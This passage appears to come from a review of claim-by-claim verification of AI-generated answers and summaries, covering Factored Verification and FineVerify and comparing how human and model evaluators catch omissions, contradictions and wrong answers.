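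Other models did gain on average, but the size of the largest gain is unclear because the paper gives two scores, 69.0 and 61.4, for the same model and method. The clearest advantage is shorter output. With Qwen2.5-32B, the small checks needed about 28 tokens (word fragments) of output per solution, compared with about 1,600 for eight written assessments.

### Checking claims and requirements one at a time

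Language models have checked text claim by claim since at least *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023). This method splits a summary into claims and has a model check each one against the source. If the model gives probabilities, the method multiplies them to estimate the chance that the whole summary is right.

On 4,000 test items, the method raised ChatGPT's accuracy at spotting summaries with invented content from 61.2% to 71.2%. When ChatGPT listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, it scored only 63.3%, so most of the benefit came from the separate prompts rather than the list. GPT-4 improved only from 75.5% to 76.2%, perhaps because it could already keep track of the claims.

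The authors then examined about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific papers. They agreed with every verdict that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of the verdicts that a claim was unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims they agreed on were subtle mistakes that they thought they would probably have missed by themselves, such as slightly exaggerating a paper's findings.

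*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions that require a long web search. A model splits the question into requirements that the answer must meet. A search agent then proposes an answer, and the model looks for evidence on each requirement and labels it "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The answer's score is the share of requirements labeled "supported". If all of them are, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set limit, and returns the answer with the highest score.

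With up to four attempts, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 67.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. Most of the gain came from having several answers to choose from. A method in which the same model gave each answer one overall score is a more relevant comparison for format. It reached 64.7% and 75.2%, so separate checks added about 3 and 2 points. Differences this small are uncertain because the test sets had 64 to 200 questions each.

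Zhao and colleagues also reviewed samples of the splits and verdicts by hand.

| What people reviewed | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Splits that kept every requirement | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Verdicts the reviewers agreed with | 114 of 118 | 142 of 148 |
| Checks that wrong answers passed | 26 of 60 | 67 of 83 |

The one faulty split involved a question about an author who "was nominated twice for a writing award". Gemini turned this into one nomination for each of two different awards, which would exclude an author nominated twice for the same award.

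These splits were much better than the ones Weir and colleagues examined, of which only 27% passed. The models are newer, but the task is also easier. The requirements are explicit in a search question, so the model only has to separate them. To split an argument, the model has to work out what the conclusion depends on, including unstated assumptions.

### Where models and people are alike, and where they differ

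People and AI models both find omissions harder to notice than contradictions. Park and colleagues gave six models the same flawed moral reasoning that they had shown to people. The models detected 30 to 68% of the omissions and 70 to 94% of the contradictions, while people detected 39% and 69%.

The models' results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. They detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one based on a list of error types, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. People got only the general question, so it is unclear whether a list of error types would help them as much.

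Splitting an answer into parts can lead both AI and human evaluators to reject more correct work. This usually happened with models that used premises or small claims, and it also happened with the people in He and colleagues' experiment who judged each fact first.

A long list of checks is obviously less of a problem for an AI evaluator than for a person. One set of search questions had about 13 requirements per question, so checking four answers to one question could take about 52 checks. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took 33 seconds to check an answer against three passages. At that speed, 52 checks would take almost half an hour. GPT-5-mini did the whole task, including the searches, for about $0.44 per question.

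Context may also affect people and models differently. Removing unrelated steps generally helped models, but some of Ought's human judges accepted false claims about films because they saw too little of the review. A list of premises might suit people better if the rest of the solution stayed visible, though Mukherjee and colleagues tested only models. The list would show people where to look for the reason behind a step, which mathematicians already seem to do when they read proofs.

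People can also do things that a model's tools don't allow. One search question depended on how many mammography machines Finland had in 2023, but the relevant web page showed the 2022 figures by default. A person could have changed the year from a menu, but the model couldn't use the menu, so it labelled the requirement "not found".

A format that helps a model may also fail to help people because a program combines the model's verdicts. FineVerify compares exact scores, so one unsupported requirement can be enough to rule out an answer. A person reading the same list might be impressed by how many requirements are marked as supported. At the rate in the reviewed sample, a wrong answer from Gemini to a question with 13 requirements would have ten or eleven marked that way. In He and colleagues' experiment, people often accepted the wrong verdict even after seeing a wrong subanswer.
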